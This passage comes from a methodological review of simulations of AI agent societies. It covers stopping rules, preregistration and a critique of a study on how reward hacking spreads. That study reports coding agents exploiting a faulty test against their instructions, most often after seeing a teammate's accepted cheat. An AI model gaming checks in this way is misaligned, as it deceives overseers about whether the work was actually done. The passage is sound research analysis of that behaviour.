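Running small societies for short periods also reduces computing time. In the study of cloned agents, the 56 main runs took about 90 processor-hours, or 1.6 per run. But a short run can miss behaviour that takes days to develop, as Kade's thefts did, and a small group may settle on a different convention from a large one. Small societies are best for finding out which settings matter, and researchers can then use a few large runs to check whether the answer holds. When agents face only a limited number of situations, sampling from stored choice probabilities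 takes even less computing time.

Researchers can also stop early if the answer is clear, but they risk stopping when the result looks good by chance. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tests after each fifth of the planned runs and stops at the first P-value below 0.05 will still report one about 14% of the time. Requiring a P-value below about 0.016 at each of the five checks reduces this to 5%.

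Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, propose a stopping rule that doesn't use P-values because, they argue, anyone who runs a simulation enough times can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Under their rule, a researcher starts with at least 30 runs and divides the variance of the results by their mean. The researcher then adds runs one at a time and stops when this ratio has changed by less than a chosen threshold for a set number of runs in a row.

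The rule doesn't depend on which condition is ahead, so it reduces the temptation to stop when the results look favorable. But a stable variance doesn't guarantee a precise answer. If every run succeeds, the variance is zero from the start and the rule ends the runs as soon as it can, even though thirty successes are compatible with a true rate of 88%. The ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. Recording the fishery's catches in kilograms instead of tons would multiply it by 1,000, so the universal threshold that Lofgren and colleagues hope for can't work for all outcomes. It would be simpler to decide in advance how narrow the 95% interval has to be and stop once it is that narrow.

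Preregistration, recording the design and analysis before seeing the results, makes runs more convincing because the researcher can't choose the most flattering outcome afterwards. It doesn't reduce the number of runs. Zheng and colleagues didn't preregister the personality test as their main outcome. They also measured how readily agents gave in to a majority and how consistently they worded their position, and conversation had a clear effect on these in only one of the two scenarios. Readers have to trust that the team would have given the personality test the same prominence if its result had been the opposite.

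### Seventeen experiments and 20,000 agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, combined several of these savings. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. The agents work on programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. They are instructed not to write code that caters to specific tests and to report a task that can't be done.

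In one experiment, teams of 4 and 16 agents worked for three rounds and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Several later experiments had no live teams. Vaid took code from an agent that had cheated, placed it in a record of teammates' work and showed the record to many agents separately. Only one feature of the record changed between conditions. For example, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the share of agents that cheated from 96% to 68%. Since these agents never influence each other, each is an independent observation of how the model reacts to that record, and each requires one coding session instead of a whole society. The method can't show how often such a record would arise, so the live teams were still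 necessary.

Before each of the 17 experiments, Vaid wrote down the design, the main outcome, the analysis and a predicted range of results. He chose the sample sizes by simulating experiments with the rates he had seen earlier. Most conditions had 84 agents, more than were needed to detect effects this large. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 17% to 58% on GPT-5.6 Terra, the smallest increase among three models in one comparison. By the formula for comparing two rates, detecting that increase takes only 18 agents per condition. The protocols will become public when a journal publishes the article, so outsiders can't yet compare the plans with the results.

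The total of 20,111 agents overstates the evidence. It counts an agent once for each round it works, and about 80% of the total ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The largest experiment accounts for 9,167 of the total, but it had only 2,292 agents, observed in four rounds and divided among 12 networks.

Each network had 256 members, including one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. In some networks the honest agents posted warnings, and in others they stayed silent. After three further rounds, 12% of agents cheated in the networks with warnings and 30% in those without. Judging from the published counts, each percentage comes from only four networks. Vaid acknowledges that the experiment had little power to detect whether the shape of the network matters.

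The networks also covered only two programming problems. Cheating spread on one, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the other. The number of problems matters more than the number of agents for estimating how often cheating spreads through a large network, and two problems with opposite results are too few for an estimate.

The same issue affects the study's most reassuring result. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. If these are 84 independent observations, its true rate of cheating in this situation is at most about 4%. But the study usually used 14 problems with six attempts at each. If attempts at the same problem always turn out alike, there are only 14 independent observations, and the upper limit is 23%.
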